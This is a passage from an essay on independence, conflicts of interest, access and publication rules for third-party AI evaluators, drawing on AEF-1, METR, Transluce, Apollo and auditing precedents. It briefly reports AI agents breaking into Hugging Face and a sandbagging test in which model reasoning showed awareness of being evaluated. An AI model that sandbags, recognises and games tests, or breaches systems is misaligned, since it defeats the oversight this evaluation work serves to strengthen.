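A similar protection used to cover the heads of many American agencies. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let a president remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of the three. The Court sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which ended this protection for the commission and left similar agencies without a secure basis for theirs. The Federal Reserve may be an exception, since the Court called it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in a related order in May 2025.

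Congress could create a federal commission to score AI systems and write fixed terms and grounds for removal into the law, but it could no longer count on the courts to enforce them against a president who wanted a more lenient commissioner. The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes could have the same weakness. This matters less for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, because it is part of the Commerce Department and its director never had such protection.

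The ruling concerns the president's power over federal officers, so it doesn't apply to state agencies or an ordinary non-profit. But being legally private doesn't guarantee an exemption. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms, is legally a non-profit corporation. In 2010 the Supreme Court nevertheless treated its members as government officers and struck down the rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission could dismiss them only for cause. The commission removed the board's chair in 2021. A private AI evaluator that exercises powers delegated by the federal government could face the same argument.

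### What happens when someone declares a tie

A charter can respond to a conflict of interest in three main ways. Disclosure puts the tie on record and leaves the person in place. Recusal takes the person off one decision. Exclusion bars the person from a role, perhaps for a fixed time. Suppose an assessor left Company A eight months ago. Under disclosure, the report on Company A mentions the old job. Under recusal, the assessor works on Company B instead. Under a one-year exclusion, the body couldn't have hired the assessor yet.

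The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology take an intermediate approach, letting panel members with a relevant tie discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. The panel can still draw on these members' knowledge, but a persuasive member can influence a decision without voting on it.

Transluce requires staff, board members and supervised contractors to report potential conflicts. It always recuses people who work for a developer, or have a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. It also counts the interests of a person's spouse, partner or dependant. For other ties, it can choose recusal or closer supervision. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) also provides for recusing anyone with a financial interest in the organisation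 being evaluated. Apollo charges the organisations it evaluates market rates but refuses separate grants and investments from them.

METR uses a broader test, which Bak-Coleman quotes from its policy. Staff write down every detail of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This can catch ties that nobody thought to list, such as a close friendship. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to judge how the outsider would react. A charter could give the decision to an ethics officer who doesn't work on evaluations, and let both the assessor and the company appeal.

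### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) is the AI industry's main attempt at a common rule. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published it on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) states that METR staff contributed to the standard, so some of the organisations it binds helped to write it.

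The document runs to about 19 pages and sets conditions for independence, access and transparency. It ends with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside a report. Three of its sections deal with conflicts:

- Section 2.2 requires that the system provider (the company whose system is under test) "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and put it into practice.
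- Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Specific questions follow, including whether a competitor holds equity in the evaluator and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor.

Section 2.2 is a prohibition, while section 2.4 relies on disclosure, so an evaluator can have several awkward ties and still comply if it reports them. Recusal depends on the policy each evaluator writes under section 2.3, and these policies differ.

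### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has so many loopholes that it makes captured evaluations look independent. His simplest objection is that the employment question covers only people who work for both sides at the same time. Someone who left the company last month, or who hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals also ask about the past; PNAS, for instance, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

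The most serious of his three examples comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR had told readers about the talks even though the checklist had no question about them. But disclosure is a weak remedy here because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the conclusions and have to rely on the evaluators' impartiality.

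His second example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among other companies. The checklist in that report doesn't mention his earlier job. METR promises to disclose any unmitigated conflict, so it may have judged that this one was minor or that it had dealt with it, but readers can't tell which. The remaining case is Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks and is listed as a contributor to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Transluce's automatic recusal covers only people who currently work for a developer, so past consulting falls under its general duty to report potential conflicts, and Transluce decides how to handle them.

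Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 mentions only control by the provider, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. His example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show any control by Anthropic, and that section 2.4 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) goes further than AEF-1 by saying that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators. This would rule out control by a rival but not a small shareholding.

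On family, the questions cover direct shareholdings of a spouse, partner or dependant, but Bak-Coleman points out that an evaluator could avoid them by giving shares to a sister. Relatives' jobs raise the same problem. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. If so, there was no board seat to disclose at the time. A charter could prevent such doubts by requiring assessors to report any approach that an assessed party makes to their spouses, and by barring new appointments for some months after a finding.

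He also objects that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Neither Transluce's revenue figures nor METR's public list of donors shows which donors hold such stakes. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) traces the source of one grant. METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. An evaluator could ask every donor who gives more than a set amount to declare holdings in frontier developers, and publish the answers.

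The best reply to these criticisms is that AEF-1 is a minimum. Section 2.4 begins with a general duty to disclose, which covers recent jobs and pending offers even if the checklist has no question about them, and section 2.3 allows stricter policies. METR's disclosure of the job talks is an example. None of these cases shows that a tie changed a finding, so they are evidence of exposure to capture more than of capture itself.

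Evaluators also reply that they have few people to choose from. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. One commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the movement of staff between laboratories and evaluators to that between Wall Street and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which needs staff who understand finance.

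A good argument against broad exclusion is that it shrinks the pool of qualified assessors. Suppose 60 people are qualified to assess frontier AI, and 36 of them worked for one of six developers in the past two years, six at each. A rule excluding everyone who worked for a developer in that period would leave 24 people. A rule excluding only those who worked for the company under assessment would leave 54, although 30 of them would have worked for its rivals.

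But the size of the field is no argument against disclosure, because disclosure excludes nobody. PNAS has a 48-month period for reporting interests, and AEF-1 could adopt the same period without losing any evaluators. Bak-Coleman is right that the checklist needs questions about past jobs, job talks and a wider circle of relatives, because "No" answers to narrow questions can reassure readers more than they should.

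### What auditors may not do

Accountants have stricter rules, which mostly prohibit ties that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose. The table compares AEF-1 and one evaluator's policy with the rules for auditing American companies.

| Tie to the assessed party | AEF-1 | Transluce | American auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past job | General duty to disclose | Staff report it if it may be a conflict | No work on the audit of any period in which they were employed there |
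| Talks about a future job | General duty to disclose | Staff report it if it may be a conflict | Report at once and leave the audit until the talks end |
| Own or spouse's shares | Disclosure | Recusal if the interest is significant | No direct holding of any size for those on the audit |
| Sibling in a senior financial post | General duty to disclose | Staff report it if it may be a conflict | The firm cannot count as independent while the sibling's relative is on the audit |

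Under the accountants' rule on job talks, the METR evaluator would have had to leave the Anthropic assessment. The rule on past jobs is less strict than it looks, and Cunningham might well pass it, because METR's report covered February and March 2026, after he had left OpenAI. A fixed waiting period of one or two years after leaving a company would be easier to apply to AI, because a model under test may contain work done long before its release.

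The equity rule is the easiest to copy, and Anthropic already accepts it for its evaluators. Shares in a frontier developer can be worth more than an assessor will earn in a career, and their price may depend on the assessor's finding. Former employees may be unable to sell shares in a private company quickly, however, so a charter should bar them from that company's cases until they have sold. It should treat shares in a direct rival the same way, since a low score for one company could raise the value of its rival's shares.

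Cooling-off periods also apply to people who leave. In the European Union, the partner in charge of auditing a listed company must wait two years before taking a senior management post there. The American rule, from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, restricts the audit firm instead. If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief financial officer, for example, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year.

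An AI assessment body should apply the ban to both the person and the company, through the employment contract and the assessment agreement, rather than copy the American version. Most companies dislike losing their auditor, but Company A would want to lose the evaluator that gave it a 38, and under the American version it could do so by hiring one member of the team. The ban will make recruitment harder, because many evaluators expect to work at a developer some day. The body could pay departing assessors while they wait. If six leave for developers each year and each gets $200,000, the cost is $1.2 million, or 6% of a $20 million budget.

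### Bias that no disclosure form catches

Even an honest assessor with no shares and no job offer can lean towards one side. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002), in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, argue that most bad audits come from unconscious bias rather than corruption. They asked 139 professional auditors to judge ambiguous accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts complied with the rules, even though the client was imaginary and nobody's fee depended on the answer. The experiment is limited, however, because real auditors face penalties that may make them more careful.

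The three researchers say that ambiguous evidence strengthens the bias, because people can stretch it further than clear evidence, and that attachment to the client does too. They also say people are more easily biased when they approve somebody else's judgement than when they make their own. Frontier AI assessments often meet all of these conditions. METR found that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Embedded evaluators work beside the company's staff every day, and METR reviews risk reports that companies have written about themselves.

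Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove the bias it creates and may make it worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average when they kept the incentive secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it, perhaps because they felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate. The estimators made some allowance for the conflict, but not enough, and their guesses went up. Strangers estimating the value of coins differ greatly from professional evaluators, so the result supports keeping disclosure and adding other safeguards.

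One safeguard is to keep scorers from knowing which company they are scoring. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit and asked them to predict the judge's award. Their predictions differed by about $18,600 when they knew before reading the file whether they would argue for the plaintiff or the defendant, and by about $6,900 when they learned their role only afterward. An evaluator who works in a company's offices will know which company it is, but the assessment body can have somebody else score the test transcripts with the company's name removed.

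Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and that METR should hire an accounting firm to review its ties in public. This proposal is sensible because METR wouldn't have to judge itself. Separate offices would also be a simple remedy. An evaluation body can't forbid friendships in a small field, but it can assign assessors to companies where they have fewer friends.

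### The charge of a shared outlook

Evaluators are also criticised for thinking alike. Bak-Coleman argues that most of the Forum's members belong to a network that grew with effective altruism funding, and that staff move freely between its charities, the companies and the evaluators. He asks how people would feel about an organisation that evaluated oil companies and was funded by charities whose donors had invested in those companies. He objects to the whole structure, so the objection would stand even if every individual were honest.

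The charge combines the suspicion that friends and investors of the companies will score them too high with the suspicion that people who fear catastrophe will score them too low. These biases might cancel out in an overall grade, but they might also make an evaluator severe about distant dangers and lenient about ordinary harms such as fraud or discrimination. The choice of what to test may therefore reveal a shared outlook among assessors better than the scores do.

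Defenders can reply that beliefs differ from interests. People who study a danger for years often do so because they take it seriously. Courts accept that judges, too, hold general opinions about their field. In 1972 Justice William Rehnquist, declining to step aside from a case, wrote that a blank mind on constitutional questions would show that a justice was unqualified rather than unbiased. The usual ground for removing a decision-maker is having prejudged the particular case. A rule that excluded people for their general opinions would also be easy to abuse, because Company A could search every critic's old essays for a reason to object.

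That reply protects individuals, but it doesn't solve the problem of a body whose members all share one outlook. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends that companies embed several organisations with different viewpoints and let them say publicly where their conclusions differ. A single body could do something similar with two panels. Suppose a panel worried mostly about catastrophe gives Company A a 38, and a panel sceptical of such risks gives it a 47. Both scores are below the pass mark of 50, so the finding doesn't depend on the panel's outlook. If the scores were 47 and 53, it would, and the body should publish both scores and explain the disagreement.

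### Protecting the assessed party

Most conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent leniency, but ties can also make an assessor too harsh. An assessor might hope for a job at a rival, depend on donors who dislike the company, or want the attention that a damning report brings. A former employee may be loyal to an old employer or resent it. Bak-Coleman cites Page Hedley, who heads the evaluator Guidelight, as an example of the revolving door because he once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. But in 2025 Hedley helped organise a public campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, so the company would have more reason than the public to question his impartiality.

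Company A should therefore learn the assessors' names and declared ties before the work begins, and have perhaps ten days to object. An objection would need evidence of a tie or of prejudgement, and an outside officer would rule on it. A tie to a rival should count as much as a tie to Company A, though that would leave only 24 of the 60 people in the invented field with full rights. The cardiologists' compromise could help by letting former employees of rivals run tests but not vote on the score.

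The company shouldn't be able to reject assessors without giving a reason. If it could reject ten of those 24 people, it would choose the strictest ten. The company should be able to object later if a new tie comes to light, but a low score alone shouldn't count as evidence of bias. When an objection succeeds after publication, a fresh team should repeat the disputed part of the assessment, and the body should publish the new result whether it is higher or lower.

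## Access to the system and control over publication

An evaluator with secure funding and no ties to Company A can still test only what Company A lets it see. Financial auditors are in a stronger position. British law gives them access to a company's books at all times and makes it a crime for managers to knowingly mislead them. American listed companies must have an audit, and if they dismiss their auditor, they must publicly report the dismissal and any recent disagreements with the auditor within four business days.

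An AI evaluator usually has no such rights. The developer owns the model and its training records, decides what the evaluator sees and when, and doesn't have to invite the evaluator back. Kalkar and colleagues observe that frontier companies largely control which questions outsiders ask, who runs the tests, what the public learns and how people interpret the results.

The hope of future access can influence an evaluator even if nobody makes a threat. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 can't deal with this, and imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report partly because he fears the company won't invite him back. There are few frontier developers, so losing access to one is serious even for an evaluator that takes no money from it. A charter can't force a company to grant access, but the evaluation body can insist on access agreements that last several years and on a public explanation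 from any company that ends one early.

### From scope to release

An assessment usually has six stages: scope, confidentiality agreement, access, draft, redaction and release. A company that expects a low score can weaken the finding at any of them, often without breaking a rule.

An evaluation's scope determines what its report can reveal. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some severe risks come from models that a company uses internally, or from weak controls around a model. A company with poor internal monitoring can offer only its public chatbot for testing and get an accurate report that misses the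 problem.

The confidentiality agreement determines what the evaluator can publish later. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publication and classed the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract as confidential. An evaluator under such terms might not be able to explain what it had left out. OpenAI describes the review as a check on confidentiality and accuracy, and METR and Apollo Research have published reports after going through it. The excerpts are evidence of how much power a developer can have over publication, but not evidence that OpenAI used that power to suppress a finding. However, METR's chief executive has recalled that under its early agreements METR had no formal authorisation to alert anyone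 if it found something worrying.

Once the work begins, the company can give evaluators too little access or give it too late. Some outside evaluators have had more than 20 working days of access before a model's release, while others have had less than a week or none at all. A small computing budget can also hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British test of hacking skills in which a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59% over a budget of 10 million. An evaluator with only the smaller budget would have underestimated the danger, and performance was still rising at the larger one.

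The same document describes Apollo's test of whether the model GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly. Without access to the model's reasoning traces, a record of its intermediate steps, Apollo would have had only this reassuring result. In 52% of the samples, the traces contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control cases.

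Companies often see the draft before anyone else, which is fair because evaluators make mistakes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September 2026 give developers time to fix problems before publication. This reduces harm, but the evaluator's report should still give the original score. Otherwise Company A could raise its score from 38 to 55 by fixing only the faults the evaluator found, while the faults the evaluator missed would remain.

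Redaction can remove the evidence and leave the conclusion looking like an unsupported opinion. It can also make the worst findings less public than the others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information about biological risks into three levels (public, shared among trusted networks, and private), and the level can depend on the result. Restricting details that would help someone build a weapon is sensible, but someone other than the developer should decide which level applies.

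Finally, the company can delay publication of the finding. If Company A's $400 million loss is in sales spread evenly over a year, each week of delay is worth about $7.7 million to it, and six months are worth $200 million. By then the company may also have a newer model and can dismiss the finding as out of date.

### The September 2026 letter

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators, which more than 100 people signed in a personal capacity. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and also the heads of several evaluators that would benefit from its demands. The letter has five clauses:

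1. Companies should use independent evaluators who keep full editorial control. The clause also covers ownership and conflicts of interest, and rules out any reward that depends on the findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations and let them disagree in public, with the company's staff as well as with one another.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies should limit non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators speak to the board promptly and without a filter, and allow publication after a time-limited redaction process. The permitted grounds for redaction are intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety.
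4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including systems, data, tools, offices and candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Exceptions protect data that belongs to customers and other outsiders.

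The clause on transparency would do the most to protect a low score, because it limits secrecy, redaction and delay. But it does not specify how many days of delay are allowed, and a company could describe almost any detail of its model as intellectual property. The clause on retaliation mentions lawsuits and funding but not a refusal to renew access, which is the easiest form of retaliation for a company. The signatories acknowledge that their list is incomplete and want someone to standardise and enforce such conditions.

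### What evaluators and developers have promised

SecureBio, which tests whether AI could help people create biological threats, helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard. It requests versions of a model without safety filters, and it states in its public reports when its access was too limited to judge a risk. It chooses its methods and controls the text of its reports. Developers may point out confidential business information in a draft, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions. It also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so that the company can't present the findings out of context.

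Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on each. This makes it harder for the developer to rely on general assurances. But if the developer writes the claims, it can leave out subjects where it expects to do badly, so evaluators should be able to add their own.

The Frontier Model Forum sides with developers on access. It wants assessors to receive only "the minimum information necessary" and to demonstrate good security first. It would let developers choose when and how deeply to involve assessors. Its report has no rule on who controls the text, how long a redaction review may take or whether assessors can reach the board.

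| Source of the terms | Who controls the report | What the developer can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | The evaluator | Material on the five listed grounds |
| SecureBio | SecureBio | Confidential business information, but not unfavourable results |
| Apollo's OpenAI pilot, quoted by Mowshowitz | Apollo, which publishes two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
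| OpenAI, 2025 contract excerpts | OpenAI must approve publication | All confidential information, including outputs of unreleased models |
| Frontier Model Forum | No rule | Sensitive intellectual property, such as training data and model weights |

The published terms are weakest on deadlines. SecureBio sets no deadline for a developer's comments, and the 2025 excerpts set none for OpenAI's approval. One excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but two years is a long time for a finding about an AI model. Neither SecureBio's principles nor the 2025 excerpts provide for evaluators to contact the board.

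### What the autumn 2026 pilots granted

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The access was considerable but narrower than Altman had promised.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish its requests and say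 which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides a workspace but does not pay Transluce.

Transluce controls its report, with two exceptions. It can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request the redaction of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Since most of what happens inside a company is non-public, the second ground for redaction is far broader than any in the Forum's letter. Disagreements go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the full, unredacted findings, so managers can't hide a bad result from it. But no outsider has a role in settling disputes over redactions.

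Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project in which six people will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI therefore gains less by refusing, since readers will know about it.

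METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can see test records and monitoring data. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that the access was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well deter employees with bad news from speaking up. OpenAI replied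 that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and the pilots are far shorter than that. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

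### Insufficient evidence as a finding

If an evaluator can report only on what it has seen, a company can improve its result by withholding the worst evidence. When financial auditors can't get enough evidence, they can issue a "disclaimer of opinion", a public statement that they can't judge the accounts. Kalkar and colleagues similarly propose that AI evaluation reports should separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator couldn't assess, and that a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence should be a valid outcome.

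Suppose Company A is assessed on ten tests worth 10 points each. It would earn 34 points on six of the tests and 4 points on the other four, for a total of 38 out of 100. If it withholds the data for those four tests and the body averages the rest, it scores 34 out of 60, or 57%, and passes.

The body can avoid this by reporting a range. If the company earns s points on the tests that the body could run, and the missing tests are worth w points, the full score must lie between s and s + w. With a pass mark of 50, the rule is:

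- pass if s ≥ 50
- fail if s + w < 50
- insufficient evidence otherwise

Company A's range is 34 to 74, so the finding is "insufficient evidence". Withholding a test can reduce s but never increase it, so withholding one can't turn a fail into a pass. The rule also lets a company keep some secrets and still pass. For example, a company with a true score of 60 could withhold one test on which it would have earned 8 points and pass with 52.

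Company A may still prefer a finding of insufficient evidence to a fail. If a fail costs it $400 million and insufficient evidence costs $100 million, it saves $300 million by withholding the data. The rule therefore works only if customers, insurers and regulators that require a pass do not accept insufficient evidence in its place.

The report should also explain why the evidence is missing. A company that refused a reasonable request deserves less sympathy than one that never had the information. Businesses that use another company's model often can't explain in detail how the developer built it. Kalkar and colleagues recall that Michigan's unemployment agency, which depended on a software contractor for data, failed to give state auditors complete and timely information. If the evaluator ran out of time, it should finish the missing tests quickly. Otherwise, it could deny a company a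 pass by requesting more data than anyone could provide.

Evidence that the evaluator doesn't know about is a harder problem, because the evaluator can't report that it's missing, so conversations with staff matter as much as access to documents. Von Arx told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing".

### The burden of proof

Some critics in the AI safety community think that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because evaluators assume that companies may continue their work until somebody demonstrates a danger. They argue that companies should have to prove their work is safe, since leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction. The UK AI Security Institute has stated that its tests are not meant to certify any system as safe, so a company that passes them has proved little. The critics add that evaluations matter only if the law makes someone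 act on them, and that work on evaluations diverts effort from getting such laws passed.

A rule that counts gaps in the evidence against the company answers part of this objection, because a company that needs a pass then has to supply the evidence for one. But a company that doesn't need a pass can still release its model, with the finding on record. The critics are right that a charter alone can't change this. Only a law, or a customer or insurer with enough power, can make release depend on the result.

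Defenders of evaluation reply that in countries such as Britain and the United States, anyone who wants a new regulation has to persuade legislators that it is necessary, and evaluators' findings can help. They point to American drug regulation, which became stricter in stages. Since 1962 manufacturers have had to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe, but Congress built this rule on earlier laws and an existing agency. A future AI law could likewise use existing evaluators. Their argument seems more plausible than the claim that evaluation prevents regulation, though neither side has strong evidence about what legislators would have done without evaluators.

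If developers bear the whole burden of proof and nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, every company will fail, and the scores will no longer distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Before testing begins, the body should therefore publish what evidence would be enough for a pass. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a written plan that sets out the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed, with reasons for any later change. Company A would then know what it had to prove, and the evaluator couldn't demand more after seeing a good result.

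### Security and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit access and publication. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, can run it without the developer's safeguards. An evaluator that works with competing developers could pass ideas from one to another, and a detailed report on a weakness can help attackers exploit it.

Most of these risks justify controlling how evaluators see information, not denying them access. Kalkar and colleagues suggest security checks on evaluators, enforceable confidentiality and controlled environments that restrict copying. Evaluators who mishandled secrets would lose their designation and face legal consequences. They also cite the EU's Digital Services Act, under which researchers must show that a data request is necessary and proportionate, and companies can propose alternatives. Embedding evaluators in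 the company can also help, because they work on its machines and sensitive files can stay in the building.

Evaluators also need secrecy, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues. The paper examines cryptographic and hardware methods that could protect both a developer's model and an evaluator's tests. Without such protection, an evaluator that runs its tests on the company's own computers may reveal them to the company.

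Proposals differ more on what the public should see. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and an oversight body, and give the public a structured statement of the scope, result and limitations. In its letter, the Forum asks for the public release of findings and evidence, apart from permitted redactions. Fuller publication is better for a body whose findings might cost a company $400 million, because outsiders can then check whether the score was fair, which protects both Company A and its users.

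Security is also the best argument for delaying publication, but it doesn't apply to every fault. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which follows AEF-1's requirement 5.4, distinguishes behavioural flaws from security vulnerabilities, which are reproducible weaknesses that attackers could exploit to cause near-term harm and that have a feasible technical fix. Transluce tells developers about these vulnerabilities before publication, as computer security researchers do. Most problems with a model's behaviour or safeguards count as behavioural flaws, for which the case for waiting is weaker.

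### A model redaction clause

For the invented body, the charter could contain the following clause, in which all days are working days:

1. On day 0 the body sends the full draft to Company A's management and its board.
2. By day 10 the company may correct factual errors and request redactions. Each request identifies the exact words, the ground and the harm that publication would cause. The body treats silence as consent to publish.
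3. The only grounds are trade secrets, exploitable security vulnerabilities, personal data, customers' confidential data and information that would help someone cause serious physical harm.
4. Nobody may redact the score, the general nature of a finding, the terms of access or the list of requests that the company refused.
5. By day 15 the body decides on each request and gives reasons. For every redaction, the report states the ground and whether the missing text affects the conclusion.
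6. On day 20 the body publishes the report, with a reply of up to 1,000 words if the company wants one. If the company has appealed to an outside reviewer, only the disputed words stay hidden until the ruling.
7. The body may withhold the technical details of an exploitable vulnerability for a further 60 days while the company fixes it. The outside reviewer may extend this once, by 30 days.
8. Redactions expire after two years unless the company shows that the original ground still applies. Redactions of personal data don't expire.

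Suppose the draft explains how Company A's monitoring software works and reports that it missed seven of ten test attacks. The company could probably remove the explanation as a trade secret, but not the failure rate. If delay is worth $7.7 million a week to the company, the four weeks between draft and publication would be worth at most about $31 million.

The fourth rule could occasionally be dangerous, since even a general description of a finding might lead attackers to a weakness. The charter could let the outside reviewer, but not the company or the body, postpone that description for the same period as the technical details. The score would still appear on day 20. The company also needs a remedy if the body leaks the draft, because it can lose sales over a leaked score of 38 before it can correct an error. The access agreement should make the body liable for leaks by its staff, up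 to a fixed amount that would not bankrupt it.

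## How scores are set, changed and protected from gaming

A redaction clause can keep a low score public only once the assessment body has produced one. The decisions that determine the score come earlier, and readers of the final report usually can't tell whether someone altered any of them.

### From raw result to published score

An evaluator runs the system on a set of test items (individual questions or tasks) and keeps the raw outputs. A grader, either a person or another AI model, marks each output against a scoring guide. The body then combines the marks, giving some tests more weight than others. Someone reviews the total, and the body compares it with the pass mark and publishes it.

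The weights alone can decide whether a company passes. In the example of the ten tests, Company A earned 34 of 60 points on six tests and 4 of 40 on the other four. If the body made the six tests worth 90 points and the other four worth 10, the company would get 51 + 1 = 52 points and pass with the same answers. Those weights might be reasonable if the six tests covered the worst dangers, but somebody could also choose them after seeing the results.

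A party that wants a different score can pressure the people who produce it or tune its system to the test. Outsiders would struggle to detect either from public records. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test), only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results diverged by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Differences in set-up probably explain many of these gaps, but such differences would also make an altered score hard to notice.

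### How China kept its place in Doing Business

The best-documented case of pressure on scorers comes from the World Bank. From 2003 to 2019 its *Doing Business* report compared countries by how easy they made it to start and run a company. The last edition ranked 190 countries on 41 indicators, using about 490,000 data points a year. The Bank depended on many of the governments it ranked, because they were its shareholders and clients.

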